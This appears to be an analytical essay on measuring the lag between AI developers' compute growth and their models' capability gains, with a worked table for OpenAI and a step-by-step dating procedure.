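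Anthropic's computing power grew by a factor of 5.7 in 2025, which was close to its usual pace. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company's spending on computing power has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million. Since a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, fourfold growth in spending should give about 5.2-fold growth in capacity. On a logarithmic scale, 5.7-fold growth is only 6% faster than that.

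Devoting a larger share of that capacity to one training run could have had more effect. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an early 2026 jump in scores might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain. If Anthropic doubled the share of its chips used for its largest run while its capacity grew 5.2-fold, training compute would grow 10.4-fold. On a log scale, that is 1.4 times the usual growth, but only for a year.

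METR guesses that AI itself, by helping researchers, caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would require by treating capability as training compute multiplied by the effect of better methods. If training compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double.

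A skeptical comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's long-running thread, offers a simpler explanation. According to the comment, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so overall progress is not four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic's speedup might reflect the same gains from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier.

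OpenAI's scores give this some support. They rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 17.7 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. The scores alone can't show whether Anthropic adopted an old method late or began AI-assisted research early. But the two companies sped up about a year apart while relying on the same world supply of chips, so a single lag behind world chip sales can't explain both changes.

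### Why the lag is hard to estimate from the trends

Sliding the spending curve along the capability curve until they match best doesn't identify the lag when both rise steadily. Suppose the capability index equals a constant c plus b times the logarithm of the input L years earlier. If the input grows at a steady rate r, the index at time t equals c + brt − brL, plus another constant for the starting level. The lag affects only the fixed term −brL, so a longer lag with a higher c fits the data equally well.

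The actual figures almost fit this pattern. For 2024, 2025 and 2026, the correlation between the year's best index score and the logarithm of new chip capacity is 0.99 with no lag, 0.99 with a one-year lag and 0.95 with a two-year lag. Three points are too few to distinguish these correlations, and monthly data would add little because most of the extra points would lie on the same rising lines.

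Economists had the same difficulty with corporate research. In *Patents and R and D: Is There a Lag?* (1986), Bronwyn Hall, Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman looked for the delay between research spending and patents. They had data on many companies, but each company's spending was so similar from year to year that they could learn little about the delay.

The lag is also a mixture of delays, because AI models draw on purchases from several dates. In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott similarly modeled investment projects that take four quarters, with the cost spread evenly across them. If half of the input behind a year's models is one year old and half is two years old, the surge no longer produces a year of sixfold growth. Assuming that sales in 2021 matched those in 2022, the input grows 3.5-fold in 2024, 3-fold in 2025 and 2.5-fold in 2026.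 That gradual slowdown in growth would be hard to see in an index whose 90% range for a leading model is about six points wide.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that capability is also getting harder to measure.

Sudden changes in the input are more informative, because the same change should appear later in the output. The effect of the 2023 surge is hard to isolate because reasoning methods arrived at about the time it was due. A better test may be under way. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. If models are released 8 to 12 months after the chips are sold, Google's models, and perhaps Anthropic's, should benefit between the spring and late summer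 of 2027. A two-year lag would put the effect in 2028.

A pause in supply would also help test an estimated lag. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If the lull is real, progress should dip after the same delay as it rises after a jump in supply. If the estimated lag fits only the rise or only the dip, the match is probably a coincidence.

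When there is no sudden change, the best evidence is the dated history of individual clusters, such as Colossus 1 and Abilene. Those histories show the lag directly, without assuming how capability depends on computing power.

A comparison may remain inconclusive even when the lag is well measured. OpenAI's capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table pairs each increase with the rise in OpenAI's best public score over the corresponding twelve months, under four possible release lags.

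| Release lag | Points gained after the 2024 increase | Points gained after the 2025 increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12 |
| 6 months | 19 | 14 |
| 8 months | 21 | 12 |
| 9 months | 13 | 19 |

Assuming an eight-month lag, OpenAI's progress slowed sharply even though its computing power grew faster, but assuming a nine-month lag, its progress sped up. The result changes because o1-mini and Astra both came out in the first half of September, so the extra month moves each into a different twelve-month period. Epoch AI reduces this problem by drawing a straight line between one record model and the next. The gains in the two periods are then 16 and 19 points with an eight-month lag, and 12 and 19 with a nine-month lag. With a six-month lag, however, they are 19 and 17, so whether progress sped up or slowed still depends on the lag.

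### Dating inputs and outputs consistently

The following procedure avoids most of these errors.

1. Choose one event to date every model, such as first access for outside customers. Developers delay public release by different amounts for different models.
2. Choose the input closest to the model. The computing power available to that developer is better than world chip sales, and world chip sales are better than total capex.
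3. Date the input by when the chips started working. Sales figures from Epoch AI need about another quarter for installation. Capex needs separate delays for chips and buildings.
4. Use the stock for questions about what a developer could train, and the flow for questions about what recent spending bought. Don't add the age of the chips to a lag that already starts from the stock.
5. Take the lag from clusters with known dates, and use a range. For large models, five to nine months from a sufficiently large working cluster to release is a reasonable start. Post-trained updates of an old base model need a separate estimate.
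6. Compare logarithmic growth in the input over one period with the gain in capability over a period of the same length, shifted by the lag. Draw a line between record models so that a single release date doesn't decide the result.
7. Check whether the lag itself changed. If it grew by three months in a year, a quarter of the input's growth for that year hasn't reached released models yet.
8. Repeat the comparison with the shortest and longest plausible lags. If one shows an acceleration and the other a slowdown, the data can't settle the question.
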